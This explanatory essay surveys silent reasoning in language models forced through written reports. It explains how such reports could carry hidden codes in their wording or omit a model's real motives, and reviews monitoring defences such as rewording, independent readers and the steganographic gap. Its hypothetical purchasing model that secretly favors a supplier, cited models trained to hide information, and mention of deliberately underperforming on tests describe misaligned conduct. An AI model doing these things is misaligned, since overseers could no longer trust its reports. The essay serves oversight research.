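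They had added the loops late and with little training, but studies of models trained with loops from the start also find that loops require a lot of compute. Schwethelm and colleagues estimate that a 410-million-parameter model with four loops performs like a 580-million-parameter conventional model but takes as much compute to train as a one-billion-parameter one. *CHASE* (2026) likewise found that deeper conventional models predicted text best at equal compute, although looped models remained competitive on practical tasks.

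The main exceptions are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Sukthanker and Cameron cite two studies in which looped versions of these models beat conventional ones with equal compute. Wang and colleagues' results are also favorable after instruction tuning. Their model trained on 400 billion tokens used as much pretraining compute as a standard run on 600 billion. It slightly outscored a standard model trained on a trillion tokens on both mathematics tests but scored lower on both programming tests.

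A text bottleneck would remove only the hidden state that crosses from one segment to the next. Loops that finish within a single token could still run in every segment, so their benefit would remain. The full-bandwidth comparison, which found gains of up to 3.6 points, comes closest to measuring the loss. Sukthanker and Cameron's largest gain at equal compute was 6 points, for a 0.8-billion-parameter model with additional pretraining. For models of this size, the bottleneck would probably lower mathematics and programming scores by a few points at most. This is an extrapolation from other designs, and it may not hold for a much larger model trained to reason silently from the start.

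### Where text has the advantage

In a comment on Arike's (2025) *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning*, nostalgebraist argues that comparing a single token with a hidden vector makes text look worse than it is. Each token carries little information, but a model can write as many tokens as the problem requires. A recurrent hidden state has a fixed size, so it runs out of room if a task requires storing too many intermediate results before combining them. The cache for a written chain of thought grows with the text, which lets the model "write out a haystack and then find the needle in it".

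Fan and colleagues' results fit this argument. Their method's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 49.7% with 6 silent positions to 67.5% with 30 and 70.0% with 150, so it also needed enough silent positions. Coconut avoids part of the problem because its cache keeps an entry for every silent pass.

Reports have this advantage only if they can get longer on harder problems or if the old ones stay in the model's context. If each 300-token report replaces the last, the model again has a fixed-size memory, and a much smaller one than a cache.

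Separate words may also be more reliable and easier to correct than continuous vectors, according to *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites research that found silent reasoning more efficient for parallel computation, but written reasoning better for problems that call for random sampling of possible solutions.

Interrupting a model can also improve its accuracy. In Cao and Xie's multiplication test, most of the benefit came from shortening the context. Sukthanker and Cameron tried a rule that stops a model's reasoning shortly before it runs out of tokens and makes it answer. This raised the unlooped 0.8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 43.9% to 54.2%, more than twice the loop's gain, without extra computation per token. Required reports might also keep a model's hidden reasoning from drifting off the problem, though nobody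 has tested this.

### The price of frequent reports

Suppose a job takes 1,000 silent passes in total, however many segments it is divided into. The model ends each segment by writing a 300-token report, except the last, which it ends with a 300-token answer. Each report replaces the previous one, and the software keeps the cache for the instructions and the task. Every forward pass takes 10 milliseconds, including the single parallel pass that rereads a report.

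| | Report every 50 passes | Every 200 | Every 500 | No reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments | 20 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Tokens written | 6,000 | 1,500 | 600 | 300 |
| Tokens reread | 5,700 | 1,200 | 300 | 0 |
| Passes in sequence | 7,019 | 2,504 | 1,601 | 1,300 |
| Time | 70 s | 25 s | 16 s | 13 s |
| Positions computed | 12,700 | 3,700 | 1,900 | 1,300 |
| Longest stretch without a report | 50 passes | 200 passes | 500 passes | 1,000 passes |

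If the model writes a report every 50 passes, the job takes more than five times as long as it would without reports, and the model spends 85% of its sequential passes writing reports. With a report every 500 passes, the job takes only 23% longer, but the model can do ten times as much hidden work between reports. This raises the opaque serial depth of the 60-layer model described earlier from about 246,000 to 2.46 million.

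Frequent long reports can even make silent reasoning slower than writing everything out. A cycle of 50 silent passes and 300 written tokens takes 350 passes, so each silent pass has to replace seven written tokens to break even. With a report every 200 passes, each has to replace 2.5 tokens, and with one every 500, 1.6. In Zhou and colleagues' mixed model, each step replaced about 2.7 written tokens. At that ratio, reporting every 50 passes would lose time, every 200 would roughly break even, and every 500 would save time. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because the model can do useful reasoning while it writes.

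One remedy is to write shorter reports more often. A 30-token report every 50 passes adds as many written tokens as a 300-token report every 500, but leaves a tenth as much unreported work between reports. However, each report can then carry at most about 500 bits, so the model has to be much better at choosing what to keep.

### Which tasks should suffer most

No experiment has compared tasks in a model that reasons silently but passes only text to its later steps, so what follows is inference. Accuracy on a task should fall if later steps need the hidden state and words convey it poorly. Aswal and colleagues' experiment showed that arithmetic meets the first condition, but a running total takes only a few tokens to write, so accuracy should fall little. It should fall even less on the ProsQA puzzles, because fine-tuned models hardly needed their silent steps to solve them.

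Spatial problems are more likely to meet both conditions. For instance, a full description of a Sokoban board is long, and in Cao and Xie's tests the copied excerpts often left out parts of it. Work on a large program could suffer for a different reason. A small detail noticed in the first segment may become important in the tenth, and the writer can't know in advance which details will matter. Rereading the source files would help if they are still available, but the model would have to repeat the analysis.

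The bottleneck should also hurt performance on searches with many live branches if the model keeps those branches in its hidden state. Current evidence supports this only for small models trained from scratch. Performance should not drop on questions that the model can answer within one segment, because no report comes between the reasoning and the answer.

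## How a report can be used and still mislead

Even with a perfect text bottleneck, where later steps get information about earlier silent work only from the report, a person who reads the report may not learn everything the reader model does. The report may be coded, so that the reader model gets information from it that a person would not get from its words. It may also omit anything that later steps don't need, including the model's reason for doing the task in a particular way.

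### What a choice of wording can carry

If a writer can express "B is cheapest" in eight ways that a person would find equally natural and take to mean the same thing, the choice among them can convey log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A report with ten such sentences has 8¹⁰ versions, or about 1.07 billion, so its wording can convey 30 bits. That is enough for three prices below 1,000 that appear nowhere in the text. A model that makes 1,000 silent passes and reports every 50 writes 19 reports, which could convey 570 bits.

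A person checking such a report would find every sentence true and readable. Changing B to C would still change the order, so the report would also pass the basic perturbation test. The control that only rewords the report could reveal the code, but only if the hidden bits affect the outcome the tester measures.

The penalty on unusual language in Markovian training wouldn't prevent this either. If eight wordings are equally likely under the original model and the writer uses the choice between them to pass on a hidden result, the divergence from the original model is ln 8, or about 2.1, and the penalty is a tenth of that, about 0.2. If the choice identifies the correct answer among eight equally likely ones, the reward rises by ln 8, ten times the penalty. However, the writer could usually get as much reward by stating the answer openly. A code has an advantage only if something discourages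 that, such as a tight length limit or a penalty on certain content.

### Models that answer from selected words

Codes of this kind appeared years ago in rationale models, where a selector picks a few words from a text and a predictor has to answer from those words alone. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, note that researchers called the selected words a faithful explanation if they were provably the predictor's only input, which is the same guarantee a text bottleneck gives.

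Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it isn't enough. The two parts are usually trained together to get the answer right, so the selector can work out the answer and signal it through its choice of words. They call the result a Trojan explanation. To look for such signals, they trained a separate classifier that saw only the positions of the selected words. It correctly predicted one movie-review model's decisions 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They point out that this shows only that the predictor could have used the positions, not that it did.

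*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) shows what happens when the selector settles on an answer before it chooses the words. The task was to predict how a reviewer had rated a beer's appearance, and the selector could pass on a tenth of the review:

| Selector | Correct answers | Selected words that people had marked as relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses words directly | 82.1% | 86.1% |
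| Settles on an answer first | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| Settles on an answer first, with an adversary | 86.2% | 85.7% |

When the selector settled on an answer before choosing words, accuracy rose almost to the 87.6% that a model reached from full reviews, but the selected words became much less relevant. One review called a beer cloudy, "pretty gross" and like swamp water, but a selector of this kind passed on little more than "looks", "no" and "no". The adversary in the last row is a third model that tries to answer from the words left out. Training penalizes the selector if the adversary succeeds, so the selector has to pass on the informative words.

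In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) describe an extreme case in which a selector showed a predictor only one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and the predictor still named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. One pixel carries very little information about a digit, so the selector must have recognized the digit itself and signaled it by which pixel it chose. A predictor trained without the selector was only 11.4% accurate on the same pixels, about the level of guessing. Jethani and colleagues also proved that if the input fully determines the answer and has at least as many features as there are possible answers, the selector that scores best in joint training never passes on more than one feature.

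The problem persists, and *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) describes signs of such codes in most cases with its rationale network, usually in the position of the selected text. Its remedy was to discard versions of the model whose selections fell in clearly different places for different answers. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) reviews several other remedies, most of which add a component that receives the full text. The most effective makes the selector and the predictor share part of their network. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) work with numerical data and fill the gaps with random values from the dataset, so that a blank can't serve as a signal. They found no leakage in their experiments.

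Most of these models were small, and nothing in their training encouraged the selector to communicate in sentences. A language model starts out using words in their ordinary sense, which should make a code less likely. But the experiments do show that relying on a few words, even completely, does not by itself lead a model to use them as a person would.

### Leakage through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has to base its answer on a list of concepts that people have named. For a photograph of a bird, one network gives each concept a score, such as 0.9 for black wings, and a second network names the species from the scores. Leakage is information in the scores that doesn't belong to the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes the condition for one kind of leakage as

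I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y),

where C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the model's representation of it, and Y is the species. Whether a bird has black wings is a yes-or-no fact, worth at most one bit. But scores of 0.91 and 0.94 both mean "yes", and the second network can learn to treat them as different species.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best possible accuracy from the true concepts. For example, if perfect knowledge of the concepts allowed 80% accuracy and a model reached 88%, the leakage would be 8 points. It also warns that human corrections can make such a model less accurate, because replacing a score with the true value deletes the extra information. Similarly, if a person corrects a small mistake in a coded report and performance drops, the mistake may have carried information that the later steps used.

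A low leakage score doesn't prove that a bottleneck is good, however. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found almost no leakage in one of them, because that model bypassed its concepts and predicted the answer from the image.

Leakage has two main explanations. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) cites a study in which training both networks together caused significant leakage, even when the concepts were made independent of one another. It also cites the hypothesis that a list of concepts can be too small for the task, so the model encodes other information in the scores. Very short reports could create similar pressure. This supports Redwood Research's worry that a tight limit could encourage a model to hide information in its wording, although a report, unlike a fixed list of concepts, can state any fact.

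One remedy is to round each score to yes or no before it reaches the second network, as in the hard concept bottleneck models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. A text-only design is similar, because the software passes on only the chosen tokens, not their probabilities. This removes any information hidden in the decimals but not the information in the choice of words.

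Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having. With only 22 concepts for a set of bird photographs, a model with almost no leakage identified 47.6% of the species correctly, while one with 500 additional unlabeled values reached 73.3%. With suitable training, the leaky model still responded properly when people corrected its concepts, and it weighted the most important concepts in nearly the same way as the other model. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that when the list of concepts is incomplete, a model's concepts can't fully explain its answers even without leakage, so removing leakage lowers accuracy without improving the explanation. That may be right for identifying birds, but it is less reassuring if the bottleneck is meant to reveal what a model might be concealing, because nobody can read the 500 unlabeled values.

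### Why silent reasoning makes a code easier

Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel found that models learn to pass on a finished result in disguise far more easily than they learn to reason in disguise (*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, 2026).

A model that needs ordinary written reasoning to work something out can't easily hide that work. Silent reasoning may be easier to hide, though this is an inference that nobody has tested. A silent reasoner finishes each stretch of work before it starts to write, so it never has to reason in disguise. It needs only the easier skill of disguising work it has already done, much like the selector that settled on its answer first.

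The model would still need an incentive to use a code, and as the arithmetic for Markovian training showed, a plain statement normally gets as much reward. The reader would also have to learn the code, although this is easier when the same model writes and reads the reports and is trained on both together. A developer can remove most of the incentive by never penalizing a report's content and by leaving enough room to state it. But a code that arose by accident and slightly improved performance could still survive training.

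### Reasons that the report leaves out

A report can also mislead when every word has its ordinary meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a made-up film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A selector might classify the review as negative because it mentions Iran, then pass only the word "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor also classifies the review as negative, and a person would find "disappointed" a sensible reason, even though the selector based its decision on "Iran".

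Training can favor reports that leave out important facts. Ellinson and colleagues imagine a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate on cold days, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea on warm days, so the temperature matters every day. But if a selector passes facts to a predictor and gets a better score for passing on fewer, it can leave out the temperature on all warm days, because the predictor learns that a missing temperature means warm weather. The researchers proved a lower limit on how often a system that optimizes this score will miss an important feature, and the rates in their experiments were often close to that limit.

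Jethani and colleagues had found a similar effect with artificial data in which one feature determined which of the others mattered. Methods that trained the selector and predictor together selected this feature in only 24 to 62% of cases, even though it mattered in all of them. Their own method, which trains the predictor separately, always selected it.

In these examples the predictor can infer the missing fact, but a motive in a model's weights doesn't even have to be inferred. A text-only design deletes the hidden state after every segment but runs the next segment with the same weights. If training has left the model inclined to favor supplier B, that inclination can affect every segment of a long task without a bypass and without any report mentioning it.

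### Two models with identical reports

Imagine two purchasing models, one that wants the lowest price and one that favors B. On a day when A charges 430, B 410 and C 455, both write "B is cheapest" and order from B. The report is true, and if both models normally follow their reports, changing B to C makes either of them order from C. Nothing in the report indicates which model wrote it. In terms of probability,

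odds after reading = odds before reading × P(report | favors B) / P(report | wants the lowest price).

If both models would write this report with the same probability, the last fraction is 1, so the report doesn't change the odds, and neither would more reports like it.

The two models can be told apart only when their motives lead to different orders. Suppose A lowers its price to 405. The model that chooses by price reports A. The model that favors B could falsely report that B is cheapest, which a person could check against the price table. It could report that B delivers fastest, which may be true but leaves out the price. Or it could accurately report that A is cheapest and still choose B in the next segment, so the order wouldn't match the report.

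Testers therefore need to look at many different situations. If the two models' reports differ in 1% of cases, a random sample needs 299 cases to have a 95% chance of containing at least one difference, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. The testers would also have to recognize the difference.

The main reply to this worry is that a model can favor B out of habit, but to carry out a scheme it must remember details that its weights don't contain. To divert money over ten orders, for example, it has to remember how much it has taken, from which accounts, and what it told the auditor. A model that works from reports alone has to write this down. Schulz and colleagues describe a similar argument for written reasoning. If a task requires written steps and the steps are absent, the model probably isn't doing the task, provided that it can't hide them in text about something else.

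This reply is persuasive for long plans that depend on changing details, but it has gaps. A plan might fit into a single segment. The model might recover its progress from the outside world, for example from the order history. An ordinary record such as "seven orders from B, two from A" could serve both the assigned task and the hidden plan. A simple rule can also replace a plan. If the weights make the model favor B whenever an order is small enough to escape review, the orders will look coordinated even though the model has left no note from one segment to the next.

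### Rewording reports between segments

The software could disrupt a code by having another model reword each report before the reader sees it. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues tested this on loan applications in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026). They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write summaries that secretly indicated the applicant's nationality, and to accept or reject applications based on such summaries. In their artificial data, the correct decision depended on nationality, so a model that knew only the applicant's finances could be right about 70% of the time.

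They hid the signal in the formatting, the wording or the meaning of the summary, in two versions each. Then they had a model reword the summaries with either a mild prompt or a thorough one. The table gives the share of correct decisions:

| Where the signal was | Original summary | Mild rewording | Thorough rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
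| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

Mild rewording fully removed only one of the six signals. Thorough rewording removed or badly disrupted the signals in formatting and wording, but those in the meaning survived. This is hard to avoid, because a rewording that preserves the meaning also preserves any signal in it. Rewording also can't restore a motive that the writer left out.

Thorough rewording also caused errors. A model compared the versions and judged that thorough rewording had lost or changed relevant content in 16% of the summaries, versus 3% for mild rewording. One summary presented annual expenses as monthly without changing the figure, which overstated them twelvefold.

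Such errors would accumulate over a chain of reports. If every rewording had an independent 16% chance of damaging a report, only about 4% of runs with 19 reports would finish without damage. With a 3% chance, 56% of runs would. Some of the damage would be harmless, but the model couldn't recover a lost detail because the software has already deleted the hidden state. Rewording would also add about 80% to the total time for the job with a 300-token report every 50 passes, if the second model writes at the same speed.

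Anthropic has used rewording to test for a hidden code in a model's written reasoning, without inserting the rewording between the model's steps. Anwar and colleagues write that Anthropic trains one copy of the original base model on the reasoning and another on a reworded version, then compares their performance, and they object that either result is ambiguous. If the copies do equally well, there may have been no code, or the code may have survived the rewording. If the second copy does worse, the rewording may have removed a code or only damaged the reasoning.

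### Giving reports to a different reader

A private code is useless to a reader that hasn't learned it, which is why Jethani and colleagues were able to reveal the single-pixel code with an independent predictor. Viteri and colleagues ran the same kind of test by transferring texts to GPT-2.

A developer could also use a different reader during training. Anwar and colleagues describe tandem training, a 2025 method that sometimes replaces a strong model's next tokens with tokens from a fixed, weaker model, so the strong model has to write text that the weaker one can continue. This makes the strong model perform worse, though still better than the weak one.

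Having a different model run every second segment should also help with unwritten motives, although nobody appears to have tested this in a text-only design. A preference for B in the first model's weights couldn't act directly in those segments. It could affect them only through the first model's reports, where that influence might be visible. This protection disappears if both models acquired the same preference from similar training.

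Similar models may also share a code. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to conceal information in its reasoning. Other versions of GPT-4.1 recovered more of it than GPT-5 models did. The researchers suggest that models from the same family may have similar tendencies, or that the newer models' stricter safeguards interfered. A reader from another developer would be a better check, but the two models would have to be about equally capable. Otherwise, a failure could just mean that the task was too hard for the second model.

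### The steganographic gap

Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. Traditional detection methods compare a suspicious text with a large sample of innocent ones. Anwar and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for model reasoning, because nobody has a sample known to be innocent. They propose measuring how much a text helps two models answer the same question. One is the reader, which may know the hidden code, and the other is the sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't.

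Let X be the question and whatever else both models can see, Z the report, and U the best average score that a model can achieve. The usable information in the report is the improvement it brings:

I_reader = U_reader(X, Z) − U_reader(X)

I_sentinel = U_sentinel(X, Z) − U_sentinel(X)

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two:

Δ = I_reader − I_sentinel

Dividing Δ by I_reader gives the normalized gap, 1 − I_sentinel/I_reader.

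For example, a tester might ask what supplier B charges when the report doesn't state the price. Suppose the reader and the sentinel each guess correctly 10% of the time without the report. With it, the reader is right 70% of the time and the sentinel 25%. The improvements are 60 and 15 points, so the gap is 45 points. Dividing by the reader's 60 gives a normalized gap of 0.75, which means the sentinel can't use three quarters of what the reader can use in the report.

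Anwar and colleagues checked that the measure doesn't wrongly flag a signal that anyone can read. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarize loan applications and then decide from the summary alone. In this version of the data, applicants of one nationality always got the loan and those of another never did. The training rewarded a positive tone for one group and a negative tone for the other, and penalized any mention of nationality. The model's decisions were about 90% correct, well above the 70% achievable from the applicants' finances alone.

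The sentinel was the original model, before this training. With the summaries, both models predicted the decision correctly 88% of the time. That was an improvement of about 22 points for the sentinel and 11 for the trained model, because the sentinel was less accurate without the summaries. The normalized gap was therefore −1.00, and Anwar and colleagues conclude that the tone wasn't a private code.

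That conclusion is correct, but the summaries would still mislead a person. Someone who read a negative summary would think the applicant was a poor risk and wouldn't know that nationality had determined the tone. The gap can reveal a code that only some models understand, but not a hidden reason behind text that everyone understands.

When Anwar and colleagues asked the two models for the applicant's nationality, the summaries didn't help either model, so that gap was also zero. But the tone of the summaries varied with nationality, and anyone who knew this could have inferred nationality from tone. A gap of zero can therefore mean that neither model could use the information. Anwar and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which a model first used an open signal based on tone and switched to a private one after much more training, a change that a test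 early in training would have missed.

The gap detected all six signals from the rewording experiment, ranging from 27 to 52 points. At first it overstated one of them, because the sentinel was unfamiliar with the style of those summaries and got only 48% of the decisions right. When the sentinel first rewrote each summary in its own style, it got 65% right.

A text-only design suits this method well, because the software can give the sentinel exactly the same report the reader received. But testers need questions with known answers, and those questions have to cover the subject of the hidden message. If they ask about prices, they won't find a message about delivery dates. They will also miss a message that affects behavior only after the test ends. A model that recognized the test could deliberately answer badly to make the gap look smaller, though Anwar and colleagues think this would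 be harder if testers used several sentinels and kept their identity secret.

### Asking people to predict the next step

A human reader can also take the place of the sentinel. Testers could show people a report, ask them what the model will do next, and compare their predictions with what it does. If the model consistently acts on information that people couldn't find in the report, the report may be coded, or it may be too brief or require expertise they lack.

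Two studies of rationale models used related tests with human judges. Jethani and colleagues asked two radiologists to rank four methods by whether the parts of a chest X-ray that each selected were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. The method with a separately trained predictor had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.29 to 3.57 for the others. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* instead showed people only the words that the selector had left out. In 54.0% of cases with the paper's improved method, compared with 43.5% without it, they said they couldn't tell whether the review was positive. This suggests that the improved method left out fewer useful words.

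A test on the omitted material would be hard to repeat with silent reasoning, because that material consists of hidden vectors. Asking people to predict the next step is more practical. Since the next segment may do 50 silent passes of new work, they can't be expected to predict the result of a long calculation, but they should be able to predict which supplier the model will choose or which of several approaches it will try.

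This test is expensive because it needs people who understand the task, and it becomes less useful as models take on work that few people can follow. It also misses motives that don't change the next step. In the example where B is cheapest, anyone would correctly predict an order from B, no matter which of the two models wrote the report.

### Why rewarding good-looking reports can backfire

Including these checks in training, so that a model gets more reward for reports that people or monitors approve of, can encourage it to leave out its real reasons. Suppose the reward is 1 for completing the task plus a bonus b if the report looks acceptable. A model that favors B and says so gets 1. If it places the same order but omits the reason, it gets 1 + b, so any positive bonus favors the omission. Training could remove the preference itself, but only if it also changes which orders are rewarded.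 A coded report gets the bonus too, so penalizing plain statements can create an incentive to use a code where there was none before.

Something like this has already happened with written reasoning. Schulz and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which a model trained against a monitor learned to obscure the reasoning that the monitor penalized. Redwood Research advises companies to be cautious about training on written reasoning and to consider avoiding it, even when the aim is only to discourage garbled language, because the training can make reasoning harder to monitor.

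Anwar and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to keep the steganographic gap small, and they got good results when they trained a rewording model this way. But if a developer rewarded the writer for a small gap, it might learn to be clear only about the questions in the test. Anwar and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could use the same formula to train a model to be harder to monitor.

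Keeping the checks out of the reward is safer but doesn't entirely solve the problem. If a developer trains 50 versions of a model and releases the one whose reports score best on the checks, this favors versions that are good at passing the checks, whether or not their reports are more honest. The developer would need at least one check that isn't used to choose the model.
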